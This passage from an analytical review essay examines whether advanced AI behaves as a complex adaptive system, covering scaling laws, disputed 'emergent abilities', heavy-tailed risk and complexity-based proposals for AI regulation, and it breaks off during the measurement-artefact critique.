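# Emergence, nonlinearity and tail risk in advanced AI as a complex adaptive system

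## Complex adaptive systems, scaling laws, emergence and heavy tails

A complex adaptive system is a collection of many interacting parts that adjust to one another and to their surroundings, so that the behaviour of the whole is hard to infer from the parts. Examples include road traffic, financial markets, ant colonies and ecosystems. Some AI researchers and policymakers think advanced AI is another example. They mainly mean large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then write essays or computer code. They argue that new abilities appear suddenly as models grow, small changes have large effects, and a few extreme events account for most of the harm. Others reply that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the models, or that sudden change is not emergence as complexity science defines it. The dispute matters for policy because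 a dangerous ability that arrives without warning may leave no time to prepare, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out.

Much of the argument depends on terms borrowed from physics and statistics, which people on different sides don't always use in the same way. In this literature, "emergence" has at least four meanings, and "power law" has two, with nearly opposite implications.

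### Parts, feedback and tipping points

The usual starting point is an informal definition from the social sciences. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, took a complex system to be "a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way". For Simon, the whole is more than the sum of its parts only in the practical sense that it takes real work to infer its behavior, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction. The word "adaptive" adds that the parts change what they do in response to each other. Simon also warned that very different systems may have little of substance in common, and that an analogy between them helps only if the similarities are significant rather than superficial, which is the question at issue with AI.

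Traffic illustrates feedback, in which the effects of one part's action return through other parts and cause further action. A driver who gets too close to the car in front brakes, which shortens the gap for the driver behind, who brakes as well. Feedback can damp a disturbance or amplify it. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, put 22 cars at nearly even spacing on a flat circular road 230 metres round and asked the drivers to cruise at about 30 km/h. Nothing obstructed the road. The traffic flowed for a while, then small differences in the gaps began to grow, and within about three minutes a jam of five cars had formed. It travelled backwards round the ring at roughly 20 km/h, about the same speed as jams on real highways.

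Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, repeated the experiment with different numbers of cars on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium to find how many it takes to form a jam. With up to 25 cars, traffic flowed freely, and adding cars increased the number passing a given point each minute. Jams formed with 28 or more, although with 28 to 30 the traffic could either flow freely or jam. Adding three cars, an increase of 12 per cent, was enough to change how all of them moved. This response is nonlinear, meaning that the effect is out of proportion to the cause. Physicists call this a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's organisation as one quantity, here the density of cars, passes a critical value.

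On the first day of the experiment, the ring held as many as 40 cars, but the swings in speed that mark a jam did not grow with density. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to the drivers' extreme caution and left most of that day's data out of the main analysis. A system's tipping point can therefore move when its parts adapt.

In AI, the "parts" of a complex adaptive system may be the billions of adjustable numbers inside a model, which change together during training, or the models, users and companies that react to one another. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) place language models among the complex systems that adapt or learn, alongside brains and economies, but reject most claims that these models show emergence, so calling AI a complex adaptive system does not settle whether it shows emergence.

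### More is different

The field's slogan comes from the physicist Anderson's *More Is Different* (1972), which accepts that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws but denies that one could therefore reconstruct the world from them. Large aggregates of particles have properties that can't be predicted by simple extrapolation from a few particles, so each scale needs its own concepts and research. Anderson's best case was superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in certain cold materials, which remained unexplained for thirty years after physicists had all the laws they needed to explain it.

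Another example in the same article shows how a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind. The pyramid-shaped ammonia molecule turns inside out about thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, does so at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, doing it at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms never does it, so a chemist can treat its left- or right-handedness as permanent. The same quantum mechanics covers all four molecules and no sudden jump separates them, but the sensible description of sugar differs from that of ammonia.

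Anderson also described phase transitions, the abrupt changes that matter in bulk undergoes when, for example, a liquid freezes into a crystal. These transitions are mathematically sharp only in an idealised, infinitely large system, though they are still very steep in a finite one. Both camps in the AI dispute can find support in the article, one in its abrupt transitions and the other in its new levels of description. However, Anderson doubted that the physics of simple matter closely parallels complexity in living and cultural systems.

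### Loss and the scaling laws

Despite this talk of surprise, language models look remarkably regular in another body of work. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers that start out random. Training repeatedly adjusts them so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The loss is the average penalty for the probability the model gave to the correct token, and lower is better. The standard penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens would give a penalty of about 10.8.

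Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. A good approximation is six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a model with a billion parameters trained on twenty billion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve:

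loss = (N/c)^(−k)

Here N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and k is a positive exponent. Formulas of the same form, each with its own constants, fitted the loss as a function of the amount of data and of the amount of compute, as long as neither of the other two quantities was the bottleneck. A fitted formula of this kind is called a scaling law. The exponents were small: 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss by increasing compute would take about a million times as much compute. The law was influential because it held over many orders of magnitude, so developers could train small models and calculate from them how a very expensive one would perform. The size of the exponents was not the reason, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes.

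The formula has changed since then. The original version falls towards zero, which cannot be right, because no reader, human or machine, can predict every next word with certainty. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper behind the model known as Chinchilla, therefore fitted a floor plus separate terms for parameters N and data D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) found in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

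The predictability of scaling also has limits. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula and found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they went beyond the compute of the models used to fit it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws exist even in models of four million parameters but are easy to miss. The researchers had to try 256 combinations of training settings at each size to get an accurate law, and with only four combinations no law was visible. They caution that even with good tuning, small errors compound in extrapolation.

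The larger limitation is that scaling laws predict loss, the average penalty over a large body of text, while people want to know whether a model can add, translate or find a security flaw. Scores on particular tasks follow much less regular trends. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 per cent of tasks improved reliably with scale.

### Four meanings of "emergence"

In its loosest sense, an emergent property is one that nobody designed. Engineers build a car from parts whose purposes they know, whereas the programmers of a neural network specify its outline and training procedure and then find out what it can do. CSET observes that every ability of a language model is emergent by this standard. The definition is therefore of little use in an argument, because it does not distinguish surprising abilities from expected ones.

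Other researchers call an ability emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model for it. The usual example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the user's request although it was trained only to predict text. *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes* (2023) argues that to show an ability did not come from the training data, one would have to show that the data held nothing from which the model could have learned it. Outsiders cannot do this when a company keeps its data secret, and there is no established method even for open data. If "emergent" means only that the developers did not know what the data contained, it describes their knowledge rather than the model. A chatbot's ability to produce plausible chess moves is less surprising given how many chess games are on the web.

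In AI research, emergence most often means that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. Under the definition that Wei and colleagues made standard in 2022, an emergent ability is absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and not predictable by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Krakauer and colleagues report that most of the roughly 100 papers covered by the 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* equate emergence with the discontinuous appearance of abilities. But an abrupt change can be predictable. The jam on the stadium ring is abrupt, but anyone who knows the critical density for those drivers can say when to expect it. An ability might also improve gradually, but along a curve that nobody had foreseen.

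Complexity science defines emergence more strictly, as a reorganisation that lets one describe and predict a system with a few higher-level variables instead of its microscopic detail. Replacing the detail in this way is called coarse-graining. For example, an engineer can calculate the flow of water in a pipe from pressure and volume without tracking individual molecules. Krakauer and colleagues insist that emergence of this kind need not be abrupt, so even a steep rise in test scores cannot establish it on its own. One has to examine how the network is organised inside.

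### Two meanings of "power law"

A power law, in the first sense of the term, is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Examples include Newton's law of gravity, in which force falls with the square of distance, and the scaling law for loss. Such a relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes (for loss, after subtracting the floor), so one can extrapolate the rest of the line from its first part. Krakauer and colleagues treat an unbroken line as the baseline and a break in it as possible evidence that a system has reorganised itself.

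The other meaning concerns how often events of different sizes occur. Here the power law is a distribution, in which the probability that an event X is larger than x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) ∝ x^(−a)

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* contrasts human heights with the sizes of towns. The tallest man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while New York has at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest American town. Town sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more likely than under a normal or exponential distribution. The smaller the tail exponent a, the more the largest events dominate.

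Some theories connect the two meanings. Word frequencies follow a power law, with a few very common words and many rare ones, and if the things a model has to learn vary in importance in the same way, the model's loss falls smoothly as a power law. But when Barkeshli and colleagues trained small networks to predict random walks on a random graph that contained no power law, the loss still fell as one. A scaling law is therefore not evidence of a heavy tail in the data, let alone in the harm that AI might do.

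The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution, which follows the formula exactly above some minimum size. For a tail exponent above 1, the largest fraction P of events accounts for a share W of the total:

W = P^((a−1)/a)

For the largest 1 per cent of events, P = 0.01. With a tail exponent of 1.1, the power is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the share is 66 per cent. With an exponent of 3, the power is two thirds and the share is about 5 per cent.

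| Tail exponent a | Share of the total in the largest 1% of events | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | tends towards 100% as events accumulate | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 66% | finite | infinite |
| 2 | 10% | finite | infinite |
| 3 | 5% | finite | finite |

The mean is infinite when the tail exponent, a, is 1 or below, and the variance is infinite when a is 2 or below. The average of any actual list of events is still finite, but when the mean is infinite, that average never settles as the list grows. The typical largest event among n grows as n^(1/a), so ten times as many events bring a record about twice as large when a is 3, and about eighteen times as large when a is 0.8. In the second case the record grows faster than the number of events, so the average keeps climbing. Real harms do have a ceiling, if only because the number of people is finite, so the infinite mean is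 a property of the fitted curve, not of the harms themselves. Even so, the average of past events may be a poor guide to the average of future ones.

Not every heavy tail is a power law. Newman lists bird populations and wildfires among the quantities that range over many orders of magnitude but do not follow a power law, or at least not up to the largest values. Published exponents can also be misread. Many papers, including Newman's, report the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the tail exponent, so the thresholds for an infinite mean and variance become 2 and 3. Newman gives 1.80 for the intensity of 119 wars between 1816 and 1980, so the tail exponent is 0.80 and the mean is infinite. A reader who mistook 1.80 for the tail exponent would conclude that the mean was finite and that the worst 1 per cent of wars made up only about 13 per cent of the total.

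## The case that AI shows the hallmarks of a complex adaptive system

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*. They argue that AI increasingly shows five properties found in other complex systems: nonlinear growth, unpredictable scaling and emergence, feedback loops, cascading effects, and susceptibility to catastrophic failure. They apply the list to AI systems, their development and the settings in which people use them, and they accept that it fits some kinds of AI better than others. They want regulators to learn from fields that already deal with complex systems, such as public health, finance and climate policy, whereas policy debate tends to treat AI either as a software product or as a transformation of society with unprecedented risks.

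Their article reflects an older worry among machine-learning researchers that correcting one part of an AI system may cause an unwanted adjustment elsewhere. Engineers usually make a machine safe by building it from separate modules and adding spare parts, which works well when the parts don't react to the repair. But the parts of an AI system do react, whether they are the numbers inside a model or the people who use it. Drivers react in a similar way when a city builds a new highway, which may attract so much new traffic that congestion ends up worse than before.

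In the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, Hendrycks says that competent risk management has to consider low-probability, high-impact events, including "black swans", which are essentially unpredictable.

Two policy papers present the idea to governments. *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani, 2024) states outright that AI is a complex adaptive system. It is a working paper of the Economic Advisory Council to India's prime minister, though the council does not endorse its contents. *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI* (LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues), from the American think tank New America, more cautiously calls complexity a "useful heuristic" and notes that researchers doubt whether AI has shown emergent abilities.

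### Growth in the inputs

Kolt and colleagues have good data showing nonlinear growth. The computation used to train AI models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024, or between 270 million and 6 billion times over the whole period. The datasets used to train language models have recently tripled in size each year, and corporate investment has risen more than tenfold.

It is less clear that these figures show the kind of nonlinearity seen on the stadium ring, where three extra cars changed how all the traffic moved. A quantity that multiplies by the same factor every year is nonlinear only in the sense that its graph against time curves upwards, and it is easy to extrapolate. The models have, if anything, improved less than proportionately as compute has grown. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a fourfold to fivefold increase in compute lowers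 the loss by only 7 or 8 per cent.

Kolt and colleagues also note that AI systems now outperform people at some tasks and have made several standard tests obsolete. They suggest that these gains may themselves show properties of complexity, such as emergence.

### Smooth loss and surprising abilities

The argument about emergence goes back to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They pointed out that the loss of a large model is highly predictable, but nobody can say in advance which tasks the model will be able to do. Both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model might write. Performance on that task can change quickly while the average over all text changes smoothly, just as the weather on a given day is harder to predict than the average for the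 season.

Three examples supported the claim. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8 per cent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 per cent right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent, the small versions of DeepMind's model Gopher stayed below 30 per cent, while the full version, with 280 billion parameters, reached 60 per cent. A set of Google models that write computer programs improved very little as their size grew a hundredfold, but their success rate then rose from 6 to 13 per cent as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

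Some of these figures show a more abrupt change than others. The addition scores jumped most sharply early on, when a model a little over twice the size did at least eight times as well. After that, the score rose tenfold while the model grew more than thirteenfold. The Google models roughly doubled their score when they doubled in size, which is surprising only because their scores had been flat for a long stretch before. The Gopher comparison goes from models under 6 billion parameters to one of 280 billion, so it can't show whether the score rose steeply or steadily in between. The comparison with the weather explains how a jump can coexist with a smooth average, but not why a jump comes at one size rather than another, and Ganguli and colleagues say the reason is unclear.

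They also describe a kind of surprise unrelated to model size. A language model accepts any input, so an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. A developer can therefore release a system without knowing much of what it can do.

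Ganguli and colleagues argue that predictable loss makes it safer to invest in larger models, and so speeds up the building of models whose specific abilities are hard to foresee.

### The 2022 catalogue of emergent abilities

A few months later, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gathered many more examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and called them "emergent abilities", the name that stuck. They adapted their general idea of emergence, that quantitative changes lead to qualitative ones, from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt and traced it to Anderson's *More Is Different*. In practice, they counted an ability as emergent if a model family scored about as well as random guessing up to some scale and then clearly better.

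All the models in the catalogue are now obsolete, but much of the later argument is about these results. The table lists some of the main entries, with the smallest model in each family that showed the ability. LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Gopher and Chinchilla are from DeepMind.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from written working in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10^19 |
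| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Gains from step-by-step reasoning in maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (30 subjects) | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Answering questions designed to elicit common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

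On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, and those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

Some entries concern techniques rather than tasks. For example, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved models with around 100 billion. A laboratory that tried the technique only on small models would have dropped it.

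The best evidence for unpredictability comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes, trained with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3's developers thought its left-to-right design might be at fault, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google later scaled up PaLM, which also predicts text from left to right, and the version with 540 billion parameters, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored clearly above chance. This is stronger evidence than the shape of a curve seen afterwards, because the developers' mistaken expectation was on record before the result came in.

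Wei and colleagues did not think that an ability has a fixed threshold. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 before it could do the same arithmetic. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, had not, perhaps because it had better training data. The first model that researchers successfully got to follow instructions had 68 billion parameters, but they soon did the same with an 11-billion-parameter model. These shifts are compatible with the complex-systems view, since the tipping point on the stadium ring also moved when the drivers were cautious. They are a problem for regulators, though, because a compute threshold that works for one generation of models may be too high for the next. Wei and colleagues also recognized that scoring which gives no credit for partly correct answers can hide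 gradual progress, and this became the critics' main objection.

The catalogue contains little evidence about dangerous abilities, which are policymakers' main concern. Wei and colleagues suggest that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities, but the findings they review on bias, toxic language and memorised training data are mixed. Larger models did better on one test of gender bias, but on another test bias could grow with model size when the context was ambiguous. Ganguli and colleagues concede that their examples are fairly harmless. Going from three-digit addition to, say, designing a weapon is an extrapolation, though not an unreasonable one, because the mechanism they propose doesn't depend on whether a task is benign.

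### Phase transitions by analogy

Kolt and colleagues extend the argument to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Developers can improve these models' results by using more computation for each answer as well as for training. Late in 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved over 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions of which earlier models had solved 2 per cent. The mathematician Terence Tao had expected the problems to remain beyond AI for at least several years.

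They liken such leaps to water freezing or boiling at a certain temperature, and to thought arising from the interaction of neurons. They present this as an analogy. To establish it as a finding, researchers would have to identify the quantity that passes a critical value and show what reorganises when it does. The o3 result shows that a very well-informed forecast was wrong, but it can't establish such a transition, because o3 differed from its predecessors in how OpenAI trained it as well as in how much computation it used.

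In the panel discussion *Complex systems science in the AI era*, a participant named Zhang says that logical reasoning surges once a model has enough parameters, and calls this a phase transition of the kind common in complex systems. Zhang also offers the scaling law as an example of a law that complex systems obey. If sudden change and the smooth change described by the scaling law both count as signs of a complex system, observing either one tells us little about whether AI is such a system. The view would be easier to test if its proponents specified which kind of change to expect, and where.

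### Feedback, cascades and catastrophe

Kolt and colleagues point to some feedback loops that already operate. Algorithms that predict house prices influence what buyers pay, and those prices then become data for the next prediction. Recommender systems show people more of what they chose before, which reinforces their preferences. Some workers paid to label training data have used AI models to do the labeling, so one model's output becomes training data for another.

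A feedback loop can amplify a disturbance or damp it, and the article mostly describes what could happen. If lawyers use models that are biased against consumers, and developers train new models on the results, the bias could grow with each generation. Training on machine-written text can degrade a model in some circumstances, although Kolt and colleagues note in a footnote to the preprint, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), that such text was central to developing reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. They are also concerned about the growing use of AI models to check the safety of other AI models. They think detailed forecasts of these interactions will probably be impossible, and they infer the danger of a runaway process from research on other complex systems.

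Their model for cascades is a pair of networks that depend on each other. A power failure takes down part of the internet, which causes further power failures, and these may spread to telephone networks. They say that something similar could arise in AI and "perhaps" already does. Their evidence is about foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many uses. A defect in a foundation model can turn up in every product built on it. An attack that works on one model may work on others of similar design, and training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in unrelated ways.

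Most of this is evidence of shared faults rather than of cascades. In a cascade, each failure causes the next, whereas a thousand products with the same defect can all fail without any failure causing another. Both can make failures cluster and turn a small defect into a large loss, but the remedies differ. Variety among models protects against shared faults, and barriers between systems protect against cascades. Kolt and colleagues themselves treat the degree of connection as decisive. An AI system in a closed setting, or one with few links to other systems, probably poses a less severe risk.

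The article has no data from AI for the last property, catastrophic failure. It cites financial markets, where interlocking feedback loops have caused sudden crises, and then describes a hypothetical accident in which an AI system running a wastewater plant malfunctions and discharges untreated waste, harming human health and marine life. If AI also controls the water supply that cools data centres, a single failure could spread further. Catastrophe could also begin without a technical defect, if commercial pressure leads companies to put AI into high-stakes uses without sufficient safeguards.

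The preprint uses the term "tail risks" for this property, while the published article uses "catastrophic failures" almost throughout. The two terms mean different things. One plausible route to disaster is enough to show that a catastrophic failure could happen, but a list of scenarios can't show that AI has a heavy tail, because that depends on how often harms of each size occur. Neither version estimates a tail exponent or any other feature of the distribution of harm.

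The evidence for the five properties varies widely. Measurements support the growth of inputs, and observations support the surprising abilities and some of the feedback loops. Beyond these, the argument relies increasingly on comparisons with power grids and markets, so the properties that most concern a regulator have the least evidence from AI.

### What regulators should do about it

Those who see AI as a complex adaptive system argue that current law focuses on the wrong risks. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition equates systemic harm with large harm, and that the harms of a cascade are often ones nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

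They propose three principles. Regulators should be able to act early and on a large scale. They should revise rules as they learn, as managers of fisheries or forests try to do. They should also be willing to act on incomplete evidence. For example, a regulator might tighten a safety standard based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, without waiting for a full study of how likely or serious the danger is.

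Sanyal and colleagues go further and reject the Act's sorting of AI systems by risk. They think no such classification can stay valid in a system subject to butterfly effects, where tiny changes can have enormous consequences, because a use that looks harmless today may prove dangerous tomorrow. They would put partitions between AI systems whatever their apparent risk, like firebreaks, and give people manual overrides at critical points. They also propose open licences and audits for core algorithms, clear rules on liability, and a specialist regulator. They are encouraged by financial markets, which are just as hard to control but have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too far.

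Their evidence for butterfly effects in AI is weak. They cite the finding that facial recognition systems made more errors on darker-skinned women, who were underrepresented in the training data, but this is an example of poor data giving poor results rather than of a tiny change being amplified. The proposal also brings back some of what it rejects. Several people would have to approve any "high-risk" action, so somebody must still decide beforehand which actions are high-risk. The firebreaks are better justified, because a barrier can contain a failure even if nobody predicted where it would start.

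Researchers who agree that AI is complex disagree about which institutions should govern it. Sanyal and colleagues want one agile regulator with a broad mandate. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* uses complexity science to argue for spreading decisions across many overlapping institutions. LaForge and colleagues propose a global observatory to track risks, which could be a network of regional offices. They also favour legal liability as a stabilising feedback, because a company that has to pay for the damage its product does has a reason to make the product safer. They are more nervous than Kolt and colleagues about acting early, and warn that policymakers who panic over a new AI function may regulate it in a way that locks in some of its more dangerous aspects.

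### When harm multiplies and precaution adds up

The argument for acting early comes from the pandemic. Malcai and Shur-Ofry (2021), in *Using Complexity to Calibrate Legal Response to Covid-19*, observe that courts normally weigh a restriction against the harm already visible, so a small harm justifies only a mild measure. This fails when harm grows exponentially. The United Kingdom had 13 confirmed cases on 24 February 2020, 677 two weeks later and 12,647 two weeks after that. Closing the borders at 13 cases could have done a great deal if combined with contact tracing. At 12,647 it could have done almost nothing, because a few more infected travellers would have made no difference. Malcai and Shur-Ofry therefore suggest an "inverse proportionality test", under which a strict measure may be easier to justify early, when the harm is smallest and least certain.

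Shur-Ofry and her co-authors apply the same reasoning to AI. They start from the precautionary principle, a legal doctrine that allows regulators to act before anyone has proved a danger, and that often requires anyone proposing a risky activity to show first that it is safe. Critics object that the principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives up the gains from new technology. Kolt and colleagues reply that when harm spreads quickly through connected systems, the losses from delay multiply, while the losses from early precautions often only add up.

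Suppose that a fault in a widely used AI tool causes $10,000 of damage in the first week, and that the weekly damage doubles every week after that. A safeguard that would prevent all of it costs $100,000 a week. The table compares this fault with one whose weekly damage also starts at $10,000 but grows by only $10,000 each week.

| Weeks | Total cost of safeguard | Total harm, growing by $10,000 a week | Total harm, doubling weekly | Probability of the doubling harm at which the safeguard breaks even |
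|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $500,000 | $150,000 | $310,000 | not worthwhile |
| 10 | $1 million | $550,000 | $10.2 million | 10% |
| 15 | $1.5 million | $1.2 million | $328 million | 0.5% |
| 20 | $2 million | $2.1 million | $10.5 billion | 0.02% |

In the first week, the safeguard costs ten times as much as the harm it prevents. Over ten weeks, it is worth having if there is a one in ten chance that the harm will double every week as feared. Over twenty weeks, a chance of about one in 5,000 is enough. If the harm instead grows steadily, the safeguard barely pays for itself after twenty weeks, even if the harm is certain. A regulator who knows that a harm multiplies can therefore justify acting on evidence that would be much too weak for an ordinary risk.

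The example does not yet show that the regulator should act in the first week. A regulator that watched for five weeks and brought in the safeguard only if the damage was doubling would accept at most $310,000 of harm and save $500,000. Waiting is a mistake only if the early harm is hard to see or the safeguard works less well later. Both were true of Covid-19, since slow exponential growth is hard to tell from steady growth at first and border closures lost their effect within weeks. Some AI risks may be similar. For instance, a company that publishes a model's parameters can't recall the copies, though it can usually withdraw or repair a faulty product that runs only on its own computers.

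The argument also depends on the burden of precaution growing linearly rather than exponentially. Kolt and colleagues give the example of extra guardrails after worrying test results, and the assumption seems fair for a measure of that size. It is more doubtful for a measure that delays a whole technology, because the benefits of AI may compound too. If the burden of the safeguard in the example also doubled every week, it would always be ten times as large as the harm, and the harm's exponential growth would give no reason to act.

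Most of all, the reply depends on the harm multiplying. An infection multiplies because each case causes further cases, and a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine behaves the same way. A chatbot that gives one customer bad advice does not cause other chatbots to do the same. Even exponential growth need not be fast, as the *Microbial Primer* on epidemics points out, and it stops when it runs out of people or machines to reach. Malcai and Shur-Ofry accordingly reserve their test for risks that multiply, spread quickly and threaten a whole system. Kolt and colleagues similarly say that a cost-benefit analysis can support precaution in certain cases, depending on how closely AI systems connect with others, but they leave it to future work to establish which cases. They do not give a doubling time for any harm from AI.

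This reasoning doesn't require abilities to appear suddenly. A harm could double every week even if every ability behind it had improved gradually and predictably. Sudden abilities would strengthen the case by removing the warning period. The regulator in the example could watch for five weeks because the damage started small. If a model can do nothing dangerous at one size and a great deal at the next, there may be no time to watch, and tests on the smaller model will have been falsely reassuring. This part of the case depends heavily on the flat lines and sharp rises in the 2022 catalogue.

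## The case that sudden abilities are an artefact of measurement

A model's test score can jump even if the model has improved gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that this explains many of the flat lines and sharp rises in the 2022 catalogue. The usual scoring methods gave a model no credit until its answers were almost perfect, so its earlier progress did not show. Schaeffer and his colleagues accept that large models can do things that small ones can't, but they question whether these abilities appear suddenly and at unpredictable sizes.

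Wei and colleagues had already mentioned the suspicion that sudden abilities are an artefact of measurement, as had the researchers behind BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that supplied many of the catalogue's entries. Schaeffer and his co-authors then turned it into a mathematical model and tested its predictions.

### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from the smoothly falling loss. Because the loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token, one can work back from the loss to the probability:

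p = e^(−loss)

A smoothly falling loss therefore means a smoothly rising p. Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and that the model scores a point only if every token is right, a rule known as exact match. If each token is right with probability p, whatever happens to the others, then

accuracy = p^L

A gentler measure is the token edit distance, the number of tokens that one would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Leaving aside additions and deletions, its expected value is

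wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

Exact match multiplies the probabilities of getting each token right, while edit distance adds up the errors. Suppose, for example, that answers are five tokens long, that a model with one billion parameters gets each token right with probability 0.3, and that the loss on this task halves whenever the number of parameters quadruples.

| Parameters | Loss per token | Probability p that a token is right | Accuracy on whole answers (p^5) | Expected wrong tokens |
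|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 3 billion | 0.69 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 11 billion | 0.36 | 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 131 billion | 0.11 | 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

From each row to the next, p rises by 0.2 and the model makes one fewer mistake per answer, but accuracy rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. Someone who plotted only the accuracy of the two smallest models might conclude that this kind of model can't do the task, although the second already gets half the tokens right.

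The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the number of errors from the accuracy, for example with GPT-3's scores in three-digit addition. If an answer has three digits that are equally hard to get right, the small models' accuracy of roughly 1 per cent corresponds to 2.4 wrong digits per answer, the middle model's 8 per cent to 1.7 and the full model's 80 per cent to 0.2. The eightfold rise in accuracy from the small models to the middle one corresponds to a drop of just over a quarter in the number of wrong digits.

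The derivation is weakest at its starting point, because scaling laws describe the loss on text in general, not on arithmetic. At the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, 0.076, raising p from 0.3 to 0.9 would take a model about 80 trillion times as large. The smooth curve for general text therefore can't explain the jump by itself, and the loss on the task must have fallen much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues say that they need only a smooth fall, not a particular formula, but researchers still have to measure whether the loss on a given task falls smoothly.

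In a multiple-choice test the model only has to pick an option, so p^L doesn't apply. It gets the point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With two options, a rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 turns a wrong answer into a right one. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct one, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, makes the general point that if a benchmark reports only whether some underlying score has passed a threshold, the result can change sharply while the score changes smoothly. But a whole test will jump only if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. If some questions are much harder than others, they will cross at different sizes and the average will climb gradually.

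### Too few questions and too few models

A short test makes the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is. The smallest model in the table gets about one answer in 400 right. On a test of 100 questions, it has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero. With 1,000 questions, that chance falls to 9 per cent. Some of the tests behind the catalogue were much shorter. One of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined most closely, on logical arguments, had only 32 questions.

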